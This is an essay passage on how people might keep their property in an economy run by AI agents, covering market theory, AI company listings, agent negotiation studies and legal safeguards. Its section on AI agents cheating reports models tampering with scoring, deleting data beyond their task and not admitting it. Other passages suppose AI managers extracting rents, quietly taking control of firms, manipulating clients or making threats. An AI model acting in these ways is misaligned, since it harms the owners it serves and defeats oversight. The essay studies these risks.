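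None of this helps an owner who spends more than the agents do. The theory also assumes that total output stays within fixed bounds. Blume and Easley warn that the results may fail if output grows too quickly, and many people expect AI to cause such growth. Sharpe's arithmetic doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is the better reason for holding the market portfolio.

### When some claims have no market

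Real markets are incomplete. Nobody can buy shares in a company that doesn't exist yet, and few people can buy shares in most of the private companies that do. Blume and Easley show that accurate forecasters can lose out in incomplete markets. In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), they explain one way this happens. Optimists push up the price of an asset. Accurate investors see that saving now earns a poor return, so they sensibly spend more, while the optimists keep saving. Eventually the accurate investors' share of wealth falls toward zero. A person who thinks AI shares are overpriced could lose out in the same way, by judging the price correctly but spending the money instead of investing it.

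Incomplete markets can also protect people who know less. The same survey describes a model by Emanuela Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information and uninformed traders are not driven out. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) examines when limits on borrowing or trading can make people with differing beliefs better off. But there is little theory about traders with unequal information, which people and AI agents will have. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) reported one elaborate example in which better-informed traders drive out the others under some conditions, and called it the state of the art.

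### Millidge's case against relying on ownership

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) thinks most of the wealth will appear in the missing markets. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, he assumes for the sake of argument that people initially own everything and that the law is still enforced. He still expects their share to shrink quickly, as the share held by Europe's landed aristocracies did during the Industrial Revolution.

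One of his reasons is that capital changes form. Factories and railways had riskier but much higher returns than farmland, and they could grow in a way that an estate could not. The next forms of capital might be computing power, AI systems or things nobody has thought of. Owning most of today's capital doesn't guarantee a share of them, and the cost of switching may keep owners invested in the old forms.

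Millidge argues that nobody can own a little of everything and so avoid having to guess which form of capital will do best. In a period of rapid change, most growth comes from a few new sectors and goes to new companies, while an index fund holds companies that are already large. Nobody can index every start-up, even in Silicon Valley. Some venture funds and start-up programmes come close, but outsiders have trouble getting in, and any middlemen take a cut. A new firm that needs little money can also fund its growth from its own profits and never sell a stake to anyone.

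His third reason is value leakage, which he considers inevitable. For example, two workshops run by independent AI agents might each need 100 to start. One will make 30 a year and the other 8, but investors can't tell which is which. If they charge each workshop 8 a year, the better one keeps 22. If they charge 30, the weaker one closes and the better one looks for a cheaper investor. Taking half of each workshop's profits brings in 19 a year instead of 16, but leaves the agents with the other 19. Investors could take all the profits only if they had a monopoly on capital and knew exactly what each agent could afford to pay, which is hardest to know in new industries.

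### How fast would the leak work?

Millidge says that the original owners' share shrinks geometrically even if they lose only 1 per cent of it in each "round". After n rounds they keep 0.99^n of their original share, which falls to half after about 69 rounds. He thinks incumbents have probably captured less than 50 per cent of new value, both in the Industrial Revolution and today. At 50 per cent, the original owners' share would halve in a single round.

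He never says how long a round lasts, only that rounds pass faster when growth is faster. The arithmetic also applies the leak to the owners' whole share, which is right only if each round creates so much wealth that earlier wealth is negligible. A milder reading is that a fixed fraction of the growth on the owners' capital leaks away. With a 1 per cent leak, their wealth then grows at 99 per cent of the economy's rate. The table shows how long their share takes to halve, assuming continuous compounding.

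| Fraction of new wealth that leaks | Times the economy doubles first | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | about 2,300 | about 230 |
| 10% | 10 | about 230 | about 23 |
| 50% | 2 | about 46 | about 5 |

On this reading, a 1 per cent leak is harmless. The owners' share would halve only after the economy had doubled 100 times, to about 10³⁰ times its present size, and the economy would probably run out of materials first. A 50 per cent leak is serious, but the economy would be four times as large by the time the owners' share had halved, so they would be twice as rich as when they started. Millidge agrees that people may live far better than they do now even as their share falls towards zero.

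Income that leaks away from capital owners reduces their share of wealth only if the recipients save it. In rich countries, capital has historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of income, according to Trammell and Patel, so workers have received well over half. This did not halve the owners' share of wealth every generation, because workers spent most of their wages. AI agents with no wish to consume would save their income, so the same leak would reduce the owners' share much more.

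It also matters who gains the share of wealth that existing owners lose. The industrialists and founders in Millidge's examples were people, so their success reduced the share of older fortunes but did not change the human share of all wealth. His estimate of under 50 per cent, for which he gives no measurements, is therefore a poor guide to how much AI agents would take. A pension fund should worry about losing its share to other people or to AI agents, while someone concerned with humanity as a whole should worry only about wealth that goes to agents nobody owns.

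If people own the agents, that second leak stops, at least in principle. Millidge partly concedes this. He sees little direct economic incentive to build independent agents instead of ones that do what people want, but he expects some to appear anyway, through mistakes, through hostile people's efforts, or because businesses gradually give their agents more autonomy.

### When the entrepreneur is somebody's property

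In their December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel draw almost the opposite conclusion from the arrival of AI entrepreneurs. Today, much of the wealth from a fast-growing company goes to its founders and early employees, who may have started with nothing, so the richest people of one generation don't get all the gains of the next. Once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that people own and bequeath, the gains go to whoever already owns them, and new fortunes replace old ones more slowly.

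A reader replied under the essay that AI agents will probably own the capital themselves, and cited Millidge. Both sides expect machines to found the companies, but they disagree about whether those machines will be property. Under the law of late 2026 they are, which supports Trammell and Patel's view for now. Small investors can take only limited comfort from their argument. It implies that existing owners will keep the new wealth, but most of it would go to those who own the right companies early.

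### Private companies and cheap houses

Small new firms can grow very fast by taking customers from established ones, and they are usually private while they do. Trammell and Patel calculate from official figures that private firms' share of US corporate capital outside finance has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today. They attribute most of the rise to intangible assets such as unpublished technology. Outsiders find these hard to value, and a company that explained them to the public would give its secrets away. A large investor can send in experts under a promise of confidentiality, and will therefore pay more than the public would.

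The figures measure private firms' capital, not their earnings, and they include many family businesses that will never become very valuable. But if private firms do grow faster, listed companies will make up a shrinking share of the total. For example, if listed companies start at 81 per cent and grow by 5 per cent a year, while private ones start at 19 per cent and grow by 10, listed companies will make up only 63 per cent after twenty years. Someone who owned a constant fraction of every listed company would lose more than a fifth of their share of corporate wealth, without selling anything or choosing badly.

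Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI might reverse the trend by making private companies easier to value or by pooling small savings cheaply. They also suggest that governments could make it easier for companies to go public, or let some banks invest savings deposits more freely. But if a few people held nearly all the wealth, companies would have less reason to seek everyone else's savings.

About 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and among the poorer half of the population roughly half of all wealth is in property, usually a home. A cheap house is a poor claim on an automated economy because it produces no chips, robots, data or energy, and very rich buyers would not compete for it as a luxury. Its value comes mostly from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people and their jobs, and very little comes from the land itself. Trammell and Patel point out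 that the price of a median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Owning a house protects people's standard of living by sparing them rent, but it gives them no share in the automated economy's growth.

### What the public could buy by December 2026

Trammell and Patel complained that the sultan of Oman could invest in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but an ordinary American retirement account could not. Such accounts could invest six months later, when SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised a record $75 billion. Anthropic broke that record on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June (Dina, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, 2026) but has since delayed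 it until the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

| AI developer | Position in early December 2026 | How a small investor can own part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet shares; most broad index funds |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June | SpaceX shares; Nasdaq-100 funds |
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November | Anthropic shares; Nasdaq-100 funds from 21 December |
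| OpenAI | Private | Indirectly, through Microsoft, which owns a stake |

The Nasdaq-100 is an index of 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. More than 200 products with over $800 billion track it, and the Invesco QQQ fund will probably be the largest buyer of Anthropic's shares among them, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). New rules let some companies join the index after as few as 15 trading days (International Business Times, *Anthropic Gets Fast-Tracked Into The Nasdaq-100 Just Weeks After Its IPO*, 2026).

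Early entry gives savers a stake sooner, but at a price that has had little time to settle. Anthropic's shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price and by mid-afternoon were only 14 per cent above it. *AI: Feeding the Geese Again* (Parekh, 2026) compares index funds to geese fattened for foie gras, because they must buy the new shares whatever the price. This is Pedersen's objection in practice. Parekh quotes a JPMorgan forecast of more than $12 billion in purchases, twice Inquisitr's figure. That would be about 1.5 per cent of the money in the funds, so if the shares then fell by a fifth, the funds would take a one-time loss of about 0.3 per cent. Savers can absorb a loss of that size, though perhaps not several times a year.

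Missing a company's private years is probably more expensive. Anthropic was worth $965 billion when it filed in June, according to Dina, and $1.5 trillion when it listed, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Excluding the new money it raised, its value rose by almost half in less than six months, and nearly all of that gain went to existing shareholders. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that up to 20 per cent of the shares on offer were for retail investors. Anyone who had to wait for the opening trade paid a third more than those who bought in the offering.

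These listings weaken the case that returns will keep moving out of the public's reach. Leading AI companies need more money than private investors may be willing to supply. OpenAI recently cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped. But the next wave of companies may look more like Millidge's self-financing start-ups, if a firm of AI agents can rent its computing power and grow from its first month's profits.

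The history of earlier technologies is a reason not to hold AI shares almost exclusively, though some owners will want to now that the shares are on sale. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who traded the goods carried by rail, not to the railways' owners. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that the fast progress that makes AI valuable also makes last year's AI obsolete. This affects hardware too. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the processors used for AI lose 30 per cent of their value a year, so their owner has to earn 30 per cent a year to break even.

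Concentration is also dangerous because wealth compounds. An investment with equal odds of doubling or losing 60 per cent each year has an average annual return of 20 per cent, but one good year and one bad year turn 100 into 80. Trammell and Patel recommend unusual risks to people who start with little and want a large share of the future, though they add that most who try this will go bust. Someone who already has a stake to protect should avoid such risks.

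### Checking a portfolio

A retired couple with a house worth $300,000, a Nasdaq-100 fund worth $150,000 and $50,000 in the bank could check their position once a year.

1. They write down what each holding is a claim on. Their fund lists 100 companies, which looks like wide coverage, but 60 per cent of their wealth is in one building and another 10 per cent is in one currency. Less than a third has any direct part in the growth of businesses.
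2. They list what is missing, with a guess at whether it is growing faster than what they have. They own no banks, no companies listed only on other exchanges, no farmland and almost no private firms. A cheap global share fund would fill the first two gaps. For private firms they may have to rely on listed companies that own stakes in them, or pay a specialist fund whose fees could cancel the benefit.
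3. They add up the costs, including fund charges, trading costs and tax. A charge of 1 per cent a year reduces their share exactly as fast as spending another 1 per cent would, and it is much easier to cut.
4. They compare their return, with all income reinvested, against a benchmark chosen in advance. Sharpe recommended a passive alternative that the investor could really have bought, and warned against comparisons with other managers, who may all be doing badly.

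The fourth check needs two benchmarks. Comparing the fund with its own index shows whether the manager is costing too much. Comparing everything the couple own with an estimate of the world's total wealth shows whether they hold the wrong assets, but this takes far longer. As a rule of thumb, a shortfall can be distinguished from chance after (2 × yearly noise ÷ yearly shortfall)² years, where the noise is the typical random difference between the portfolio and the benchmark. An index fund might differ from its index by half a percentage point in a typical year, so a yearly shortfall of 1 point can be detected after about a year. If the couple's whole portfolio differs from the world wealth benchmark by 5 points in a typical year, detecting the same shortfall takes about a century.

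They cannot wait that long, so they have to watch for the causes. One is the share of corporate capital in private hands. Another is how much companies are worth by the time they list, since a company that lists at $1.5 trillion has already done much of its growing. A third would be how much independent AI agents own, but nobody yet publishes a reliable estimate.

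## Managing property when everyone else is more capable

An owner who saves enough and holds sensible assets can still lose them through documents they signed themselves. Courts will undo a sale that a buyer obtained by fraud or threats, but they generally enforce a bad bargain, even against someone who didn't understand the contract they signed. A skilled persuader can talk an owner into selling. Managers can also drain an estate through fees and favours to themselves without breaking any term the owner would know to look for.

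An owner's yearly loss from bad bargains is the fraction of their wealth they trade times the average fraction they lose on each trade. Someone who replaces a tenth of their assets every year, and does 10 per cent worse than they should on each exchange, loses 1 per cent of their wealth a year, which has the same effect as their wealth growing 1 percentage point a year more slowly. An owner of a broad index fund loses almost nothing, because they rarely trade and do so at a public price. But houses, farmland, private companies, loans and insurance have no public price, and most owners have to deal in some of these, probably using AI agents to bargain for them.

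### Agents of unequal ability

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. The company gave 69 of its employees $100 each, had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and let their agents trade without consulting them. It ran four copies of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

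An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a client about an eighth of the price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The clients didn't notice when they had the weaker agent. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the deals Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference, so clients could not make up for a weak model with tough instructions. These were colleagues trading small things in a friendly market, and I expect strangers with more at stake to exploit a weak agent more.

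*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated larger sales, of cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent had a budget. When a weak model sold to a strong one, it received on average 9.5 per cent less than a strong seller, and 14 per cent less in the worst case. A weak buyer paid only about 2 per cent more than a strong one. At those rates, an owner who used a weak agent to sell and replace a tenth of their assets each year would lose a little over 1 per cent of their wealth a year.

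Some agents also made plain errors, and the worst exceeded its client's budget in about 12 per cent of cases. Many buyers' agents revealed their budgets, and sellers then raised the price towards that figure, sometimes above the list price. Agents with bigger budgets bargained less hard, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the tightest budgets and the loosest. This is a risk for invested owners, because an agent may stop haggling if its client has a large bank balance.

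The models in that experiment are now obsolete, and newer ones make fewer serious mistakes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models, in which only the buyer was told the demand for the product. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, the middle group in 0.6 per cent and the best group in none.

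Which side got the larger share of the gain was harder to predict. Among OpenAI's models, the more capable one did slightly better. But Alibaba's flagship Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27 per cent of the gain when it sold to other companies' flagships. The biggest influence was how patient each side's instructions made it, which explained 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment produced in the split. A client can choose those instructions, but the best choice differed by model and by role. In another experiment, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the split shifted from about 70–30 to about 30–70 depending on which agent lacked information, in the opposite direction to what game theory predicts. Neither an agent's capability ranking nor game theory reliably predicts how it will bargain, so an owner who wants to know has to test it.

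*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies. Everyone could have access to a decent basic agent, or a system of credentials could let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials would protect people with weak agents from stronger ones, but would also cut them off from the parties who own most of what they might want to buy. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) adds that people's habits of using agents will be much harder to change once those habits have settled.

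Persuasion can work even on people who expect it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people shopped for a book from a list in which 20 per cent of the items were sponsored. When a chatbot only put the sponsored books first, 26.8 per cent of people chose one. When it actively promoted them, 55.5 per cent did, even though the books were labelled "Sponsored" and the researchers had warned people beforehand. People may take more care over a house than a book, but disclosure, a standard protection in consumer finance, did very little in this study.

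An owner could insist on making the final decision, but that also has a drawback, since the owner may reject proposals better than their own. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI that advised them, commented on their ideas or acted for them. They liked the adviser best (44 per cent, against 19 per cent for the delegate), but only the delegate significantly raised the group's total gain. The AI's proposals were better than people's own in every version, and people who could change or ignore them did so. The experiment measured the group's total gain, so it doesn't prove that any one person is better off handing over control.

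### What a manager earns by knowing more

Handing over control of property creates a principal-agent problem. The owner (the principal) hires a manager (the agent), which may be a person or a machine, to act for them. But the two want different things, and the owner cannot see everything the manager knows or does. The manager can usually extract a rent, meaning pay or benefits beyond the least they would have accepted for the work.

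Suppose a business earns 100 in a good year and nothing in a bad one. The chance of a good year is 80 per cent if the manager works hard, at a personal cost of 3, and 50 per cent if the manager is idle. An owner who could see the effort would pay 3 for it, but one who sees only the result has to offer a bonus for good years. Hard work raises the chance of the bonus by 30 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 10 to make the effort worthwhile. The manager's expected bonus is then 8, which leaves a rent of 5 after the cost of the effort. If results are a weaker sign of effort, so that even an idle manager has a good year 60 per cent of the time, the bonus has to rise to 15 and the rent to 9.

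The owner could instead fine the manager for bad years, but an AI agent that owns nothing couldn't pay. Competition may help more, because AI systems are cheap to copy and owners could make many of them bid for the job. AI managers might not want wages, though. They could take their rent as computing power for their own projects, or steer contracts towards their allies.

Robin Hanson argues that economists' research on this problem gives no reason to expect rents large enough to ruin people. Paul Christiano doesn't expect such rents either, but he worries that AI systems will grow rich on rents of an ordinary size and later compete with people for influence or fight them. Even a manager that takes only 1 per cent of a client's wealth each year and reinvests it at the same return will own as much as the client after about 69 years. The research is also less reassuring than Hanson suggests,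 because nearly all of it assumes that the principal reasons at least as well as the manager and knows every action the manager could take.

Beren Millidge thinks managers could take control of companies long before the owners lose title to them. Managers know how the company works and think about it all day. Investors can usually prevent only the worst abuses, and those who follow the advice to hold the market portfolio have little reason to study any one firm, because they own a little of everything. AI managers would be faster, better informed and better at coordinating with one another. Millidge therefore thinks people could permanently lose control in practice while they still own most of the economy on paper.

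An AI manager can also work exactly as its provider intends and still put the provider's interests ahead of the owner's. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) examines automated investment services, which removed the salesman's commission but kept other conflicts of interest. Providers often favour their own funds, earn money from the way they route customers' orders, and design the opening questionnaire to sell extra services. An owner who rents an AI manager from a company should ask how that company makes its money, as well as whether the model is honest.

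### How often AI agents cheat

Recent tests give some idea of how honest AI models are. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tests, which cover 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This is much like a property manager selling a client's heirloom to meet a cash target.

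InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal. But even if the lowest rate carried over to everyday work, a manager that handled 250 tasks a year would cheat on about two of them, and these might include a task as important as selling the owner's house.

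Asking an AI manager afterwards whether it cheated is a poor check. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined on hacking tasks sometimes tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. The institute found no clear trend with capability and thinks training methods make much of the difference, so more capable models will not necessarily be more honest.

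Instructions can reduce cheating by AI models, but they don't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system, which is harder to spot.

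All of these tests checked whether AIs took shortcuts on a set task, and none involved managing anyone's wealth. An AI manager with long-term aims of its own could behave perfectly on every small job until it controlled enough wealth to matter. On present evidence, the best AI managers are good enough for work that the owner or somebody independent can check, such as comparing fees or preparing a tax return, but not yet good enough to have sole power to sell assets.

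### The best case for the owner

If developers solve that problem, and an owner has a fully aligned manager as capable as any rival, Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption would apply to business as well as to saving. If an unaligned AI founds companies, buys mines or designs better chips, the manager can do the same and keep the proceeds for the owner. It can find the same strategies without spying on the rival, by using the same methods of planning and search.

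Christiano takes the underlying argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor. If people control 99 per cent of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent, people can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at gaining influence. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI, so people as a whole keep 99 per cent. They keep this share as flexible influence, which they can use for whatever they later decide they want.

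Some methods are harder to copy. A group can gain by dealing mainly with those who share its values, but a majority gains more from this than a minority does. Obscure parliamentary rules may also favour one side's aims in a way the other side cannot imitate. A single pensioner is a very small minority, so the argument applies better to their investments than to their political position.

Wei Dai also doubted that an AI could respect its client's wishes and still keep up with rivals. He argued that people make many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist, and that an AI that goes along with those mistakes will fall behind as unaligned rivals exploit them. Christiano replied that the client would ask the AI to make money and to "make sure that I remain in control of that company and its profits", rather than give narrow orders such as starting a car company. He added that if the client expects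 what rivals are collecting to be more useful, the AI should collect it too.

Dai replied with an analogy to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. A player may know that the opponent is getting better positions, but can do nothing about it except let their own computer choose every move. He seems right about clients who want to approve each step, and the people in *Choose Your Agent* who overruled good proposals are a mild example. His objection applies less to a client who lets the AI make all the business decisions and keeps only the power to spend the profits or dismiss the AI. But that client has to be able to tell, from outside, whether the AI is still aligned.

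Christiano considers misalignment the most important failure. If people can build capable AI but can't align it, they have no manager who can copy the rival's strategy for them. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that people who had solved alignment and held 99 per cent of resources would probably keep them. He found it harder to see how the world would reach that point, because in the scenarios that worry him, people deploy unaligned AI, which then gets most of the resources.

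### Ways to beat a good manager

A rival that cannot outperform the AI managing a person's property can target the owner instead. People need food, clean air and a fairly stable environment, and an AI that needs none of these could gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague or wreck an ecosystem. Christiano notes that machines also depend on complicated infrastructure, so the advantage might go the other way. As a last resort, people could go into cold storage and have their AI revive them later. He thinks this would work but that most people would hate it.

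A rival could also change what the client wants. If an AI manager's goal is to do whatever its client wants, a rival who persuades the client doesn't need to defeat the manager. Clients could protect themselves by speaking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but they would lose most of their social lives. Christiano expects people to be more willing to keep away from physical danger than to give up contact with one another. He credits Dai with a related worry, that simple ideologies may be easier to spread than complicated human values, which would let their followers recruit in a way others can't copy. The book-shopping experiment gives these concerns some support, since a commercial chatbot in 2026 could already change what more than a third of shoppers chose.

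Threats can give agents bargaining power out of proportion to their wealth. In Christiano's example, agents with 1 per cent of resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The holders of the other 99 per cent cannot make the same threat if they care about the world. Christiano had no firm view on how serious the problem is but could imagine it being a big deal. A working legal system would treat a threat to destroy the world as a crime but would probably allow milder threats, such as a software supplier's threat to withdraw a product that every hospital uses.

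AI agents may also find it easier to work together. If their goals are explicit enough to write down, several agents can agree on a compromise between them and act as one. People who don't yet know what they want would find this harder. Christiano suggests that such people could share the proceeds of joint ventures equally, keep a vote over certain uses, or hold lotteries in which the winner gets everyone's resources. A lottery preserves each person's expected share, but it is a very bad option for anyone who needs the money to live on. Christiano doesn't expect coordination to be a large problem. Dai was unsure whether it would be easy or hard for either humans or AI agents. If it is hard for AI agents too, much of their advantage disappears.

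### Deciding later what the wealth is for

Christiano hopes more broadly to separate deliberation (working out what one wants, learning about the world and settling disagreements) from competition (making money, campaigning and fighting wars). In *decoupling deliberation from competition*, he imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who let aligned AI systems compete for them while they think at their own pace. Once they know what they want, they tell the systems how to use their gains. In the comments on the post, he says his standard picture of such a world includes secure property rights and a high quality of life for everyone.

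This gives an owner a reason to want more resources than they need to live on. It also suggests that a manager should be instructed to increase the wealth, protect the client, and make no irreversible choice about what the wealth is for. The last instruction rules out some profitable deals, such as selling a family's forest to buy computing power, because the family might decide twenty years later that it had wanted the forest.

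The separation can't be complete, because deliberation involves talking to other people, which gives each side a chance to manipulate the other. Alice and Bob could think separately for a long time, but each might return with hostile intentions. They would also do well to agree on some terms early, while neither knows who will end up richer. Christiano admits that competition does some good, because people with badly mistaken beliefs normally lose resources to people who reason better. If AI managers protected everyone's wealth, those people would keep theirs. He still favours the separation on balance, and sees little evidence that societies protected this way would often get permanently stuck.

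### Land lost with a valid title

Two colonial histories show what can happen to owners when other people control the courts, the credit and the language of the contracts. These owners were at a legal and political disadvantage but were no less able than the buyers, so their cases are an imperfect guide to a world where the other side is also more capable.

The Dawes Act of 1887 allowed the US president to divide reservations, which Native American nations held in common, into individual plots. The head of a family typically got 160 acres. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell or mortgage it and paid no property tax. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. Roughly 60 million of the lost acres were land that the nations ceded or that the government declared surplus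 and opened to settlers. Individual owners lost about 27 million more, two-thirds of the land they had received.

Congress weakened those owners' protection against sale. A 1902 law let heirs sell inherited plots. The Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for anyone he considered competent, and from 1917 officials did this on a large scale, sometimes for owners who had not asked. The land then became taxable, and owners could borrow against it. Many owners sold for too little, and others lost their plots over unpaid taxes or mortgages.

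The Osage of Oklahoma negotiated better terms. A 1906 law divided the surface of their reservation but left the oil and gas beneath it in common ownership, under a federal trust. Each of 2,229 members received a headright, an equal share of the income, which they could leave to heirs but could not freely sell. By 1923 the oil brought in more than $30 million a year. Local courts appointed guardians, often white lawyers and businessmen, to manage the money of Osage people whom officials classed as incompetent, largely because of their ancestry. Some guardians bought goods and resold them to their wards at several times the price. One government study estimated that guardians had stolen at least $8 million before 1925.

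The limit on sale also made inheritance the main way for an outsider to get a headright. In the 1920s at least two dozen Osage were murdered, in several cases so that a relative by marriage would inherit. Congress responded in 1925 by barring most non-Osage heirs. The common title has kept the minerals in Osage ownership, but for years much of the income went to the managers.

New Zealand's Parliament set up the Native Land Court in the 1860s to turn land that Māori kin groups held by custom into titles that individuals could sell. Under an 1865 law, the court commonly named no more than ten owners for a block of land. Their relatives often thought of these owners as trustees, but the owners could legally sell or mortgage the whole block. An 1873 law required the court to list every owner, and buyers could then buy one person's interest at a time.

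Proving ownership was expensive. Claimants had to pay for surveys and lawyers and spend weeks in distant towns while the court sat. They often relied on credit from shopkeepers who later wanted land in payment. Anyone who stayed away could lose their claim to someone who attended. Māori held about 80 per cent of the North Island (some 23 million acres) in 1860, about 40 per cent by 1890, and 27 per cent (between 7 and 8 million acres) by 1910. The government confiscated part of the lost land after the wars of the 1860s, but most of the loss came from purchases through the new titles.

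A future owner could face the same costs if keeping a title required constant filings and disputes with AI lawyers who never tire. If a right is expensive to defend, its owner can fall into debt and lose the property to creditors.

### Protective devices compared

Lawyers have developed several protections for owners who might otherwise make ruinous decisions or trust the wrong manager.

| Device | What it prevents | What it costs | How it has failed |
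|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Beneficiaries spending or selling the capital | Fees; less freedom for the owner | The US government kept poor accounts of Native American trust money |
| Fiduciary duty | Managers profiting secretly at the client's expense | Legal action; cautious management | Osage guardians had such duties, and local courts rarely enforced them |
| Limits on sale | Sales under pressure and loss through debt | Harder borrowing; land split among many heirs | Congress relaxed the limits; killers turned to inheritance |
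| Cooling-off period | Hasty decisions and high-pressure selling | Delay; some sellers will refuse to wait | Useless to clients who never notice a bad deal |
| Several managers | Errors and theft by any one of them | Extra fees; slower decisions | Checkers miss things, share the same faults or collude |

In a trust, trustees control the property but must use it for the beneficiaries. This suits owners who fear that they or their heirs will make bad decisions, but it exposes the beneficiaries to the risk of a bad trustee. The American government was trustee for hundreds of thousands of Native Americans, and in 2009 it agreed to pay $3.4 billion to settle a lawsuit over its handling of their accounts. The beneficiaries had the right to sue, but the case took thirteen years.

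Fiduciary duty is the legal obligation to put a client's interests before one's own. Breaches are hard to detect because a client who cannot follow the manager's reasoning will rarely know when to complain, and the models that AISI tested would not reliably have told them. A judge can make a human trustee repay stolen money or send them to prison, but it isn't clear what would deter an AI manager, so the duty should also bind the company that supplies the AI.

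Limits on sale are crude, but they don't require the owner to understand anything. New Zealand now limits sales of Māori freehold land. Under a 1993 law, a sale generally requires consent from the owners of at least three-quarters of the land, and relatives get the first chance to buy. The drawback is that banks are reluctant to lend against land they could not easily sell. The American plots also show that a limit protects an owner only while legislators keep it in place.

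A cooling-off period gives a buyer or seller time to cancel a deal. European consumers have 14 days for most online purchases. This helps people who acted on impulse or under pressure, but it does much less for people who don't realize the terms are bad. The clients in *Project Deal* could have waited a month and still thought their deals fair. A cooling-off period would be more useful if it included an independent valuation.

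Of all the protections, using several managers is probably the one AI makes cheapest, because a second opinion from another model costs very little. The second model should come from a different developer, since two copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. AISI uses an AI monitor to look for cheating but still has people review the records by hand, because the monitor misses some cases. An owner can test a checker by occasionally slipping in a deal they know is bad. If the checker approves it, the owner learns at no cost that the checker can miss bad deals.

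A family with a house and an investment fund might put the fund in a trust, with a bank holding the assets. The AI manager could propose trades but could not move money out of the trust. Any sale worth more than 5 per cent of the family's wealth would wait 30 days for a valuation by another developer's model and a human trustee's signature. The family would pay somewhat more in fees and miss a few good offers. Barring the manager from withdrawing money prevents outright theft but not consistently mediocre advice, so the family would still need the yearly comparison with a benchmark.

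## Why more powerful AI agents might respect human property

Trusts, limits on sale and fiduciary duties all depend on someone to enforce them when a manager breaks the rules. If AI agents become stronger than the courts and police that restrain them, they will follow the rules only if they have a reason to. A kind AI would have one, but Hanson's retirement argument is meant to work whatever AI agents value, so the reason has to come from self-interest. Agents might earn more by trading with people than by robbing them. They might also fear that seizing human property would put their own at risk. Unlike the gains from trade, this fear could also protect people who own property but have nothing to sell.

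### Why both sides might attack first

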